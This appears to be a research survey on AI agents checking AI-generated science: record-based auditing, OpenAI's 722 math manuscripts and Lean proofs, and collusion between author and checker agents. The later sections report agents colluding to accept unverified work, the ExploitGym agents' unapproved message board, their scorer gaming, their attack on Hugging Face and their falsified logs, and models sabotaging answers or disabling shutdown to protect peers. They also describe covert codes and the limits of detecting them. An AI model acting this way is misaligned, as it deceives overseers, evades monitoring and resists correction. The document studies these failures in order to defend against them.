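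The agent listed 14 concerns about this paper. Huang coded ten of them as having no counterpart among the 21 points in the journal's published peer review. Two of those ten challenged the paper's main conclusion about its smallest transistor. One was that the paper had assumed no electrical resistance where the metal contacts meet the sheet. The agent calculated that even a very small resistance there would undo the reported performance. The human reviewers raised points about context and presentation that the agent didn't.

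This check took a lot of human work. Huang and the agent spent about a week getting ten-year-old transistor software to run correctly before the agent could begin its review, which took just over two hours. A new agent then spent another hour turning the results into a six-page comment suitable for a journal. A human reviewer later found that the comment misinterpreted the material's vibrations, because the agent had fitted a straight line to three points when the physical relationship is a curve. The comment also contained citation mistakes. Huang corrected these errors and says the main conclusion still holds.

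### Auditing the records of research

An agent can also check research without repeating it, by comparing the claims in the final report with the records of the work. Queen and colleagues tested this with their own system, DiscoveryAgent, and two others. Each system had built a program to classify variable stars, and the researchers took 50 claims from each one's account of its results. They altered 25 of the claims to make the results look better and asked an AI auditor to find the altered ones. They repeated this with five different selections of altered claims.

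With DiscoveryAgent's records, an auditor based on GPT-5.6 Sol achieved an F1 score of 0.965, so it must have found at least 23 of the 25 false claims on average and wrongly flagged at most about two true ones. With only the report, it scored 0.268, so it found at most about eight false claims. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67. The auditor therefore depended almost entirely on the records, because a plausible but inflated number looks the same in a report as a true one.

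In the earlier example, one check by an auditor with records like these would leave a residual error of about 1.4%, at a cost of about 26 per claim, even with the highest miss and false alarm rates that fit the score. The checker in that example left 6% and cost 24. But the auditor would do this well only if every error were a mismatch between a claim and the records. If a research agent uses the wrong data and reports its results accurately, the claims and the records agree. Queen and colleagues say they measured how well auditors detect errors in the records of research, not whether the science is correct.

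The organisation of the records also affects how well auditors do. DiscoveryAgent's records keep the question, report and code for each step together. The other two systems were Kosmos, which produced 50 separate bundles of notebooks and notes, and a general coding agent, which left one large working folder. The same auditor did worse on both, and weaker auditors lost more accuracy on these records than on DiscoveryAgent's. One altered claim gave the share of stars with data in a particular colour band as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the summary in Kosmos's records referred to another file for the true figure.

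All three auditors missed one alteration to the coding agent's report, the removal of a warning. The warning was that the agent had used the same validation data both to choose its best model and to measure that model's final performance. This tends to make a model look better than it is, because the model may have scored highest partly through luck on that data. The altered report contained no obviously false statement, so the auditors had no wrong number to look up. The evidence was still in the records, but they would have had to connect several separate experiments to find it.

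The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the records were organised, because the three systems had done different research and made different claims. Queen and colleagues found the same pattern after controlling for the type and difficulty of the alterations, but they were testing their own system. A cleaner test would have auditors check one project with its records organised in two ways. Many auditors would also lack such records, since only nine of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues surveyed disclosed random seeds or execution traces.

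Other tests suggest that auditors handle technical faults better than faults of interpretation. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a test in which automated checkers with access to logs detected nearly all inserted execution failures but fewer mismatches between a paper and its code. In another, agents reviewing student projects reliably caught technical problems but missed problems of interpretation and context. Validation was also the weakest stage in PaperBenchX, and the mistake in Huang's transistor comment was one of interpretation.

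In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that human auditors did little better than chance at telling deliberately flawed research from honest research. The best models did somewhat better than the human auditors, though that difference may be due to chance.

In the experiment described earlier, Queen and colleagues gave eight human reviewers an hour each to look for errors. The four with an audit agent found an average of 3.5 inserted errors, compared with 0.25 for the other four. But 19 of the 33 problems that the reviewers with the agent reported did not match any inserted error. Some may have been real errors, and others were probably false alarms that a person would have to rule out.

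A false alarm can be quick to rule out when the auditor cites its evidence. In one case, the audit agent flagged a numerical error, and a reviewer who doubted it pointed to a figure in the paper. The agent then recognised that it had compared two different quantities and withdrew the objection. A failed replication rarely comes with such specific evidence, so a person may have to go through the agent's whole attempt to find out whether the paper or the agent was wrong.

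## OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Nobody had planted errors in them and there was no answer key, so mathematicians had to check them like any other new research, except that several hundred arrived at once.

OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems during an internal evaluation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 families, which can include a main result, its consequences, companion arguments and alternative proofs. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, but reading one can take much longer. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveyed 38 prominent families and found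 that some manuscripts run to 170 or even 200 pages.

### What OpenAI had verified

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors. A company representative said OpenAI had released about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a formal proof in the proof assistant Lean. If about half of the results were fully verified, OpenAI may have verified the other 8% or so in some other way, or the two figures may count different things.

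No journal had reviewed the manuscripts, and Xie notes that the repository's catalogue of formal proofs lists their review status as "unchecked". OpenAI had consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel of mathematicians, about how to publish. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) points out that this consultation was not an endorsement of the proofs. The group had asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use.

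### One sign error and three withdrawals

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two other papers depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems* (2026). Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he was not surprised the error had spread and suspected people would find more.

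Counting those papers as three separate findings would overestimate the evidence. Suppose that each paper has a 10% chance of containing a fatal mistake of its own. If the papers were independent, the chance of all three failing would be 0.1%. But if two of them depend on the third, there is a 10% chance that a fatal mistake in the third invalidates all three. Each dependent paper also has a 19% chance of failing, rather than 10%, because it can fail through its own mistake or the third paper's.

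When a paper relies on a faulty construction from another manuscript, a checker can read the paper closely and still miss the error, because every step may follow correctly from that construction. The checker has to read the other manuscript to catch it.

Many other papers in the release are related in this way. Xie describes a family of three papers in operator algebra that share one architecture, so a defect in it could affect all three. He also describes a family of nine closely related manuscripts on fluid flow. If the papers in each family were always either all correct or all wrong, the 722 manuscripts would provide at most 372 independent tests of the model's reliability. Alternative proofs are a partial exception, because a result with two proofs can still be established if one of them contains a mistake. But the same model wrote both proofs, and they may rely on the same intermediate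 result.

Recording which papers depend on others can also save work. An expert who started with the faulty construction could have rejected all three papers without reading the other two.

Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits experts, while Fakti reports that OpenAI says it found the problems during an internal audit. Both could be true if, for example, an outside report prompted the audit. If OpenAI found the error within a day without help, it could presumably have done so before publishing. Fakti doesn't say whether people or AI systems did the audit, so the episode is not evidence for or against AI checkers.

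OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Its announcement listed repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer hypotheses and dependencies, and one updated citation. Some of the faults may have been more serious than the announcement indicated. Infobae, citing The Conversation, reports that OpenAI corrected papers whose errors had invalidated their conclusions. Dan Roberts of OpenAI said the company would keep adding corrections and formal proofs, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

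### What a Lean proof settles

A formal proof lets people check a result without relying on a second model's opinion. The author writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in Lean's programming language. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows by fixed rules. It applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so an untrusted model can write it. The kernel also rejects a faulty step even if the author and every AI reviewer miss it because of a shared blind spot.

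Someone still has to run Lean to check a proof. Lean lets an author mark an unproved step with the word "sorry" and continue. When OpenAI released ten results with Lean proofs in August, Quartz (2026) took a "sorry" count of zero to mean that every step was verified. But Xie warns that searching the text for such gaps doesn't show that Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, accepts the proof. Xie did not compile any of the October proofs.

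A formal proof may also cover less than the manuscript claims. Xie recorded a Lean label for the main result in 19 of the 38 families, but had only partly inspected two of them. One of those two concerns Mahler's conjecture, a problem about the volumes of convex shapes. Its manuscripts claim to prove the conjecture for all convex shapes, but the Lean label covers only symmetric ones. In five other families, only a companion result had a formal proof.

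Even when a Lean proof is complete, someone must compare the formal statement with the author's claim, because translations into Lean often contain mistakes. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 published theorems that people translated into Lean and reviewed. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then searched the translations for mistakes, and people checked their findings by hand. These audits found translation mistakes in 11 of the 50 statements (22%). In another seven cases, the published theorem was false as stated because the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. A larger collection called FormalConjectures has needed about one fix for every seven statements.

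AI cross-checks are therefore still useful when a formal proof exists. A theorem statement is much shorter than its proof, and a person can confirm a reported mismatch fairly quickly. Human reviewers had missed the 11 mistakes. Nobody knows how many others the AI auditors missed, although no more have turned up since the dataset's release.

A deceptive author would be most likely to hide an error in the statement or its definitions. A definition that is slightly too weak can make a famous open problem easy to solve, and the kernel will still accept the proof.

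The formal proof can also differ from the written one. In September, OpenAI released a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Its Lean proof has about 230,000 lines, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026). *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that this proof does not correspond to the one in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably still reflects a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Either way, the kernel checked only the Lean proof, not the argument that mathematicians are reading.

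Lean also can't check whether a result is new or worthwhile. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in his field. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had a formal proof.

### What 42% coverage saves

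In the earlier examples, a human check took 100 units of work. Suppose that comparing a formal statement with the claimed theorem takes 10, and that each of the 372 families has one main result. Without Lean, checking every main result takes 37,200 units. At 42% coverage, people compare statements for 156 results and read full proofs for the other 216, which takes 23,160 units, or 38% less. Even if comparing statements took no work, the saving could not exceed 42%, because people would still have to read all the other proofs.

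The results without a formal proof are also the most likely to be wrong. A result is right if its Lean proof compiles and the proof's statement matches the claim, so any errors would be among the 216 main results without such a proof. If 20% of all 372 main results were wrong, the illustrative rate used in the earlier examples, there would be about 74 errors, and about a third of those 216 results would be wrong.

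However, a missing Lean proof is weak evidence about any single manuscript, because OpenAI may not have tried to formalise it or Lean's library may lack the necessary definitions. Failed replications were similarly weak evidence.

Writing more formal proofs may take less effort than reading more manuscripts. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem and another 17 to formalise and verify the solution, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. By October 2, one AI system had produced accepted Lean proofs for 40 of the 50 *Annals* theorems. Those theorems already had published human proofs to follow, so new results may be harder to formalise.

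The effort a human check takes also depends on how well the author writes, because an expert who can't follow an argument can't efficiently confirm it or find a mistake in it. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Peter Woit, who looked at about twenty, is just as harsh in his blog post *Slopocalypse* (2026).

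### Reviews by other AI systems

The most informative AI review of the release so far used an OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra. The review tool, OSVerify, which Liu helped to develop, has one agent break a proof into parts and propose possible errors, and another decide whether each error is real. It found a nontrivial mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. Liu cites the October release as the source of these preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own review had missed. The main conclusions held after revision.

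Those 11 findings all count as catches if the checker has to judge whether each proof is sound as written. If it has to judge whether the theorem is true, a checker that rejected the papers would have raised 11 false alarms. A checker that flags every manuscript also doesn't help experts decide which ones to skip. It can still save them time by pointing to a particular step, because confirming an error is usually easier than finding it.

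The computing would be affordable. Liu estimates that a review takes one to five hours and less than a tenth of a subscription's weekly usage limit, so reviewing all 722 manuscripts would use at most about 72 times that weekly limit. Experts would then have to judge the objections to every paper.

Liu gives no false alarm rate for the 11 preprints, but OSVerify's developers measured one on proofs that experts had graded. They deliberately used a weak model, gpt-oss-120b, and compared miss rates with each method allowed to reject at most 5% of correct proofs.

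| Method | Miss rate, Putnam competition problems | Miss rate, Hard2Verify | Miss rate, First Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 100% | 45.6% | 100% |
| Vote among 16 reviews | 61.6% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| OSVerify | 29.6% | 15.3% | 42.0% |
| OSVerify with a specially trained second agent | 10.4% | 16.8% | 37.7% |

A method with a 100% miss rate could stay within the false-alarm limit only by passing every proof. The First Proof problems are the closest to the October manuscripts because they come from mathematicians' own research, and OSVerify still missed about two in five of the faulty proofs in this set. The set has only 35 correct proofs, so the 5% limit allows one false alarm. All four methods used the same base model, so how the reviewers divided the work made a large difference even without a second model family, although GPT-6 Astra may perform very differently.

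By late November, nobody seems to have published a review of the October manuscripts in which another developer's models found errors that experts confirmed. Xie used AI to read the 38 families, mainly to extract reusable ideas, and says that this did not verify the proofs.

Liu does report a test across developers on a different manuscript, a proof of a number theory conjecture that he co-wrote. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra reviewed an early draft in 12 separate rounds and found no error. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, then found one. If each round had an independent 30% chance of missing the error, all 12 would miss it about once in two million cases, so the error was evidently hard for all of those models to find by ordinary reviewing. Liu chose this case to show what OSVerify can do, so it is not evidence of how often a dozen reviews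 all miss an error.

Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, tried a simpler check. She asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and it called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination", as she recounts in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). She doesn't name the result. Until experts settle whether the proof is correct, we can't tell whether the model was right to reject it or raised a false alarm. Even a correct rejection would be weak evidence of skill unless the model had also identified the faulty step.

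### Why the release gives no error rate

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%) and withdrew or revised 17 in all (2.4%). These figures count only problems that people found within about a day. OSVerify, however, found mistakes in all 11 preprints that Liu discusses. If those 11 were a random sample, one could infer with 95% confidence that at least 76% of the manuscripts contain such a mistake. But all 11 claimed progress on central problems, and their proofs may be longer and more error-prone than most.

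Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects that most of the results are correct or repairable, but that some of the proofs contain errors, perhaps serious ones. To estimate the error rate rather than rely on his judgement, experts would have to decide whether a repairable gap counts as an error and then check a random sample of the manuscripts.

Such a sample would still describe only what OpenAI chose to publish. The company released the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If OpenAI discarded proofs that looked doubtful, the model's error rate before selection was higher than the rate among the manuscripts. An overseer who applied the manuscripts' error rate to the model's unfiltered output would then accept too many false results.

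The ratio of 372 families to about 4,000 problems, 9%, is not a reliable success rate, because a family may answer more than one problem and OpenAI may have left out correct solutions that it found uninteresting. Several mathematicians also told *Scientific American* that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that the model had probably posed them itself. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems that the model failed to solve.

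A problem list fixed in advance avoids some of this selection because it supplies what Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls a "denominator". In February, OpenAI ran an earlier internal model on all ten First Proof problems, which mathematicians outside the company had chosen, and published the model's attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). According to Liu, experts judged about five solutions correct. With only ten problems, the 95% interval for the model's success rate is 19% to 81%.

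## Collusion between the agent and its checker

The checkers in the last three sections were, as far as anyone could tell, trying to find mistakes. A colluding checker deliberately approves mistakes or agrees not to look for them. To an overseer, collusion looks just like correlated errors, because in both cases the checker approves a false result.

Two models with the same misconception will make correlated errors on test questions as well as in real work, so an overseer can measure the overlap and allow for it. Colluding agents, however, can adapt to the check. If they can tell a test from real work, they may behave well on the test, and the miss rate measured there would then not predict the miss rate in real work.

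In the earlier example, an agent delivers 100 claims, 20 of them wrong, and an honest checker leaves a residual error of 6% at a cost of 24 per claim. Suppose the checker instead passes every wrong claim and still flags a tenth of the correct ones. Humans review those eight claims and find nothing wrong. The cost drops to 10 per claim and the residual error rises to 20%, but in the overseer's records, the checker looks careful and the agent looks excellent.

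An overseer can sometimes separate the two explanations by giving the same claim to a fresh copy of the checker that has never dealt with the author. The copy will probably miss the error too if the model has a blind spot, but it should flag the error if the original checker passed the claim because of a private understanding with the author. This comparison fails when every copy of the model is equally inclined to collude.

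### Three forms of collusion

Agents can collude by open agreement, through a covert channel, or through shared incentives alone (Denamganaï, 2026, *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*). The table applies these three categories to an author and a checker.

| | Open agreement | Covert channel | Shared incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Both gain when the checker passes the work | Both gain when the checker passes the work | Both gain when the checker passes the work |
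| Shared convention | Ordinary language | A code that only the two agents know | None |
| Belief about the other agent | It will keep its word | It knows the code and will act on it | It has the same reason to cooperate |
| What an overseer could observe | The agreement, in the agents' messages | The checker's reaction to the exact wording of a message | The rewards, and the checker's verdicts on claims known to be wrong |

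Collusion through shared incentives is the hardest form to detect from the agents' messages, because the agents never have to mention it. It is also the form the overseer can control most, since the overseer usually decides what the agents gain when work passes the check. For example, a company that rewards both agents for every published paper gives the checker a reason to pass weak ones.

Weak penalties leave agents with a motive to collude. In the simulated conference in *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026), AI reviewers can give an ally's paper the top score whatever its merits. The organisers have a 1% chance of auditing each dishonest score, and they suspend the offender for two rounds. A reviewer therefore loses an average of a fiftieth of a round per dishonest score, which is very little if the score gets an ally's paper accepted.

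### Agents that accept each other's unverified work

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) comes closest to testing a colluding author and checker. Two agents each examine a piece of code and record whether it has a bug. They then exchange messages and accept or reject each other's work. The rules allow an agent to accept only after reading its partner's complete log, but the logs are at least 2,000 characters long and messages are limited to 200, so an agent that follows the rules must always reject. However, each agent earns 10 points whenever its verdict matches the true quality of its partner's work, so accepting usually earns more points.

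Cahyono counts a round as collusive when both agents accept. Cahyono reports that Shi, Zhang and Yang, who designed the game, observed such rounds in 94% of runs across ten models. Some pairs agreed explicitly. One Gemini agent wrote to its partner, "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". In other pairs, one agent privately relaxed the rule and the other eventually did the same.

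Cahyono tested what would stop the collusion once it had formed. He let each pair play until both agents had accepted in two rounds, saved the history, and resumed it several times under different conditions. He used 15 histories for each of three models.

| Change after collusion had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
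| Reward stops, and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty and a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| New partner, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| New partner, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both agents lose their memory, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are the share of later rounds in which both agents accepted. Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward started the behaviour. But stopping the reward did not reliably end it, and neither did the unexplained penalty. The agents' memory of their earlier rounds kept it going. Deleting one part of that memory, such as the old messages or the agents' private notes, usually did not stop the collusion.

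With a new partner and no reward, 0% of rounds were collusive because the new partner rejected every time. The agent that had colluded before still accepted unverified work in 73% of its verdicts if it was GPT-6-Luna, 99% if it was DeepSeek and 56% if it was Gemini. If the overseer had replaced only the author, the checker would have kept passing work it had not verified.

These agents broke a rule they could not follow without losing their reward, but they were not hiding errors they knew about. Most of the harm came from the message limit. When Cahyono lifted the limit and made one agent's work faulty, the colluding partners read the full logs and accepted the faulty work in only two of 135 cases. Their collusion was closer to a lazy habit than to a conspiracy. But a checker that sees only summaries and passes work out of habit gives the overseer no more assurance than a dishonest one.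 The remedy is to give the checker the complete records, which Queen and colleagues also found decisive for honest auditors.

The experiment covers one kind of task, and Cahyono used only pairs that had started colluding within ten rounds. Pairs that take longer to start colluding might also stop more easily.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can exploit known weaknesses in software. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, which should have prevented them from agreeing on anything. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that not all the agents worked alone. For the investigation, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days.

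About 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate through a shared internal service and set up a message board that OpenAI had not approved. Between July 8 and July 13 they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they worked together to find a way to make the automated scorer pass them. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR concluded that their main goal was to learn how the scorer worked.

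The incident shows a failure of isolation rather than a corrupted review, since these agents were not checking one another's research. It is relevant because isolation is a common precaution in cross-checks, and here it failed within a day of the tests' start even though the agents had no prior arrangement. The service they used was not designed to keep its users' activity separate. Once they had a channel, they had no need for a secret code and wrote to each other in more or less plain language, giving each other assignments and developing rules for who should do what.

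Two of METR's findings cast doubt on other safeguards as well. Some agents ran experiments that could have made them fail their own task, because the results would help the group, so an overseer can't assume that an agent rewarded only for its own work will act only for itself. The agents also researched ways to falsify the logs of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained small falsified passages. An auditor that checks a report against its records therefore needs records that the agent that wrote the report could not alter.

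The investigation itself used untrusted AI to check untrusted AI. METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts to examine and delegated much of the analysis to agents that it describes as often unreliable. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that one of these agents had taken part in the attack. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, told Axios that the investigators don't believe the agent deceived them but have no way to confirm this.

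### The partner-outsider test

An overseer who finds a message board can read it, but a monitor that reads only the messages can do no better than guess whether they contain a well-made code, because coded messages look just like innocent ones. Denamganaï's test, from October 2026, is therefore based on how the recipient behaves. If a message contains a code, the intended recipient should react to its exact wording, while an uninvolved agent should react only to its meaning.

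The overseer takes the recorded prompt that the partner acted on and runs it several times to see how often the partner chooses each action. The overseer then rewords the message, keeps its meaning, and runs the prompt again. The same two steps follow with an outsider, a fresh copy of the partner's model that has the same role and public information but none of the partner's private instructions or notes. The score is

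score = change in the partner's actions − change in the outsider's actions.

The change is half the sum of the absolute differences in the probability of each action, so it runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (completely different actions). Suppose a seller keeps its price 90% of the time after the original message and 30% of the time after the reworded one, and otherwise lowers it. The probability of each action changes by 0.6, so the change is half of 1.2, or 0.6. If the outsider's choices stay the same, the score is also 0.6. Denamganaï subtracts the change that appears when the same prompt is run twice, because the agents' choices vary at random.

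He tried this in a simulated market with three buyers and three sellers, all run by the same DeepSeek model. In four of the five conditions, two sellers shared a reward. For comparison, Claude Haiku 5.5 read all the sellers' messages and judged whether each market contained collusion.

| Condition | Score (95% interval) | Markets flagged by the message reader |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 9 of 10 |
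| Shared reward, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 10 of 10 |
| Shared reward, openly stated intention | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 10 of 10 |
| Covert code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 6 of 10 |
| Covert code and a stated intention that agrees with it | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 9 of 10 |
| Covert code and a stated intention that contradicts it | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) | 9 of 10 |

The last two rows come from the same ten markets. The test's score was clearly positive whenever the sellers had a code and near zero otherwise. The message reader flagged nearly everything and judged the markets with a code and no stated intention least suspicious. Some of its nine alarms in the markets without collusion were reasonable, because the sellers whose messages Denamganaï had not scripted talked openly about minimum prices in those markets. When the message reader was given only the messages of the seller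 who sent the code, it reported no collusion in any of the 50 markets.

The test has large blind spots. It can't detect collusion through shared incentives, or a code that depends on what an agent chooses to say rather than how it says it. It also assumes that the colluding agents don't know about the test. If a convention is built into the model itself, the outsider shares it and the score shrinks. A positive score shows that two agents use a private channel but not what they use it for, so harmless shorthand might also produce one.

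Denamganaï scripted the sender's messages and told the recipient what the code meant. The results therefore show that the test can detect a code an agent follows, but they don't show whether models would invent one without instructions.

In a research check, the action would be the checker's verdict, so an overseer could reword the author's report and see whether that verdict changes more than an outsider's. The method may work less well there, because rewording a technical report can introduce or remove real errors. An AI judge found that rewording kept the meaning of 151 of 160 short market messages (94%), but the judge was the same model that had reworded them. If rewording changed the meaning of report sentences at the same rate, it would alter about 17 sentences in a 300-sentence report.

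### Agents run by different organisations

The partner-outsider test requires the recipient's recorded prompts and fresh copies of its model. An overseer may have neither if another company runs the checker. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, August 2026) considers what a monitor can detect from outside. The monitor has access to all or part of the agents' messages, tool use and the timing of their actions, but not to any agent's model or private instructions.

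Ghanem derives a limit from standard results in statistics. Let ε be the relative entropy between innocent and colluding behaviour, a measure of how different the two look from outside that is zero when they look identical. Then for any detector,

detection rate ≤ false alarm rate + √(ε/2).

If ε is 0.005 and the overseer tolerates false alarms in 1% of innocent cases, the second term is 0.05, so no detector can catch more than 6% of the colluding cases. If the monitor has access to only a quarter of the colluding agents' messages, the limit falls to 3.5%. Observing for longer raises the limit because the values of ε add up across independent decisions. Over 100 such decisions by one pair, it reaches 51%. An actual detector may fall well short of the limit.

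The limit matters for research checks because the agents need very little communication to corrupt one. The author only has to send the checker a single yes or no on whether to pass a result, and agents that send so little can keep ε small.

Ghanem plans to test a detector against agents that keep changing their methods, in settings that include a ring of reviewers who raise each other's scores. Every number in the paper's results is labeled a placeholder, so the paper contributes a theoretical limit and a plan, but no evidence that the proposed detector works.

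### Whether models favour or protect other models

The agents discussed so far had a reward or a common task. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that models also protect other models without either. According to Fortune (2026), which covered an earlier version of the research, models received a task that would lead to another model's shutdown if they completed it. They knew that the other model existed and what it had done in the past, but nobody told them to protect it. All eight models in the later version acted to prevent the shutdown in at least some cases. They introduced errors into their answers, disabled the shutdown process, pretended to comply, or tried to copy the other model elsewhere.

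Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* lists score inflation among the ways models protect their peers. A checker that inflates the research agent's score to protect it would pass false results without the research agent having to do anything. The models protected even peers they recognised as uncooperative, but they protected cooperative peers more, at rates of up to 99%.

That figure is the highest rate, not the average, and most research checks don't decide whether a model continues to exist. The experiments still suggest two easy precautions. An overseer can avoid telling the checker what will happen to the author if the work fails, and can avoid showing it the two agents' past interactions.

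A model's preference for its own writing is milder and better measured. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and ranked one another's answers. Models tended to rank their own answers higher than outside judges did, even when given marking criteria. Revealing who wrote each answer reduced this preference slightly, by an average of 0.094 places in the ranking, so hiding the author's name would not have removed it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier findings that judges also favour models from their own family, though the evidence on self-preference, described above, is mixed.

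A preference like this is not collusion, because the judge would show it whatever the author did or knew. An overseer can measure it on answers of known quality and correct for it. If a checker protects the author because of something it knows about the author, that is harder to measure, because a test may not reproduce that knowledge.

### Separate developers and separate channels

Using models from different developers reduces correlated errors and should also make silent coordination harder. Cahyono cites research showing that models from the same family more often settle on the same choice without communicating. But a model from a different developer can still collude. When Cahyono replaced one colluding agent with a different model and kept the reward, collusion resumed within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs. When both agents were new but ran the same two models, they began to collude in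 38 of 90 runs. The replacement agent could learn from the reward to accept, and its partner was already accepting.

It is hard to stop an author agent from communicating with its critic, because the critic has to read the author's work and the work itself can carry a message. A replicator can work from the research question alone. Two colluding agents would then have to arrive at the same false answer without communicating, which is much harder for a detailed result than for a yes-or-no question. Replication is therefore better protected against collusion than critique, provided that the agents are separate and someone else compares their answers.

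If the checker has to read the author's text, the overseer can have a third system reword it first. This reduces how much information a hidden code can carry but does not eliminate it. Denamganaï cites a study by Roger and Greenblatt in which rewording limited the codes they tested to about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. At that rate, a 50-kilobyte paper could still carry 150 bits, and one bit would be enough to signal "pass this". He also cites experiments in which messages designed to survive rewording usually did, and a proof that rewording can't remove information carried by the choice of what to say.

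With several checkers, protection against collusion also depends on the rule for sending claims to humans. The table extends the earlier example to three independent checkers. Those that collude with the agent pass every wrong claim and treat correct claims normally.

| Colluding checkers (of three) | Residual error if one flag is enough | Residual error if two flags are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 4.3% |
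| 1 | 1.8% | 10.2% |
| 2 | 6.0% | 20.0% |

Suppose there are three checkers and only one is honest. That checker still catches 70% of the errors if one flag is enough to bring in a human, but if the rule requires a majority, the two colluders can keep every flag from reaching one. When all three checkers are honest, the one-flag rule costs 47 per claim, compared with 24 for the majority rule, because humans have to review many more false alarms.

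### Random pairing and rewards for confirmed flaws

An author that can choose its checker, or predict which one it will get, can look for one that will collude. Choosing the checker at random prevents this. Suppose a tenth of the available checkers would collude. If the author picks one of them, the residual error is 20%, while random choice leaves 7.4% on average. If each claim goes to two randomly chosen checkers and a flag from either is enough, the average falls to 2.7%.

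The calculation assumes that checkers differ in their willingness to collude. If they are all copies of one model, they may all collude or all refuse, and it makes little difference which one is drawn, so a useful pool needs models from several developers.

Random pairing also stops two agents from building a history. Cahyono's results support this, because a new partner always began by rejecting unverified work. But agents that had colluded before kept the habit with a new partner, so the overseer would also have to clear each checker's memory between papers. The checker would then lose anything useful it had learned.

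A reward for finding flaws gives the checker a reason to break an arrangement with the author. If the checker gains 9 points for every flaw a human confirms and loses 1 for every false alarm, it gains on average by flagging any claim with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If it passes an error it is sure about, it gives up 9 points. In Cahyono's game, by contrast, accepting usually earned a higher reward than rejecting.

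Such a reward works only on agents that care about it. In Cahyono's game, an unexplained penalty had no significant effect. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident risked their own results for the group, and the models in the peer-preservation study abandoned the goal they had been given. A reward for finding flaws can also create a new kind of collusion, in which the author puts easy mistakes in its work for the checker to find and the two share the reward. Preventing this requires the author to lose at least as much from a confirmed flaw as the checker gains. The scheme also needs a trustworthy judge to confirm the flaws.

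### Replication bounties

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) proposes paying for replication directly. When an AI system's discovery starts to earn money, a third party would hold part of the income in escrow and release it to the author only if the finding is successfully replicated. The market would offer an independent laboratory or auditing agent a bounty to replicate it.

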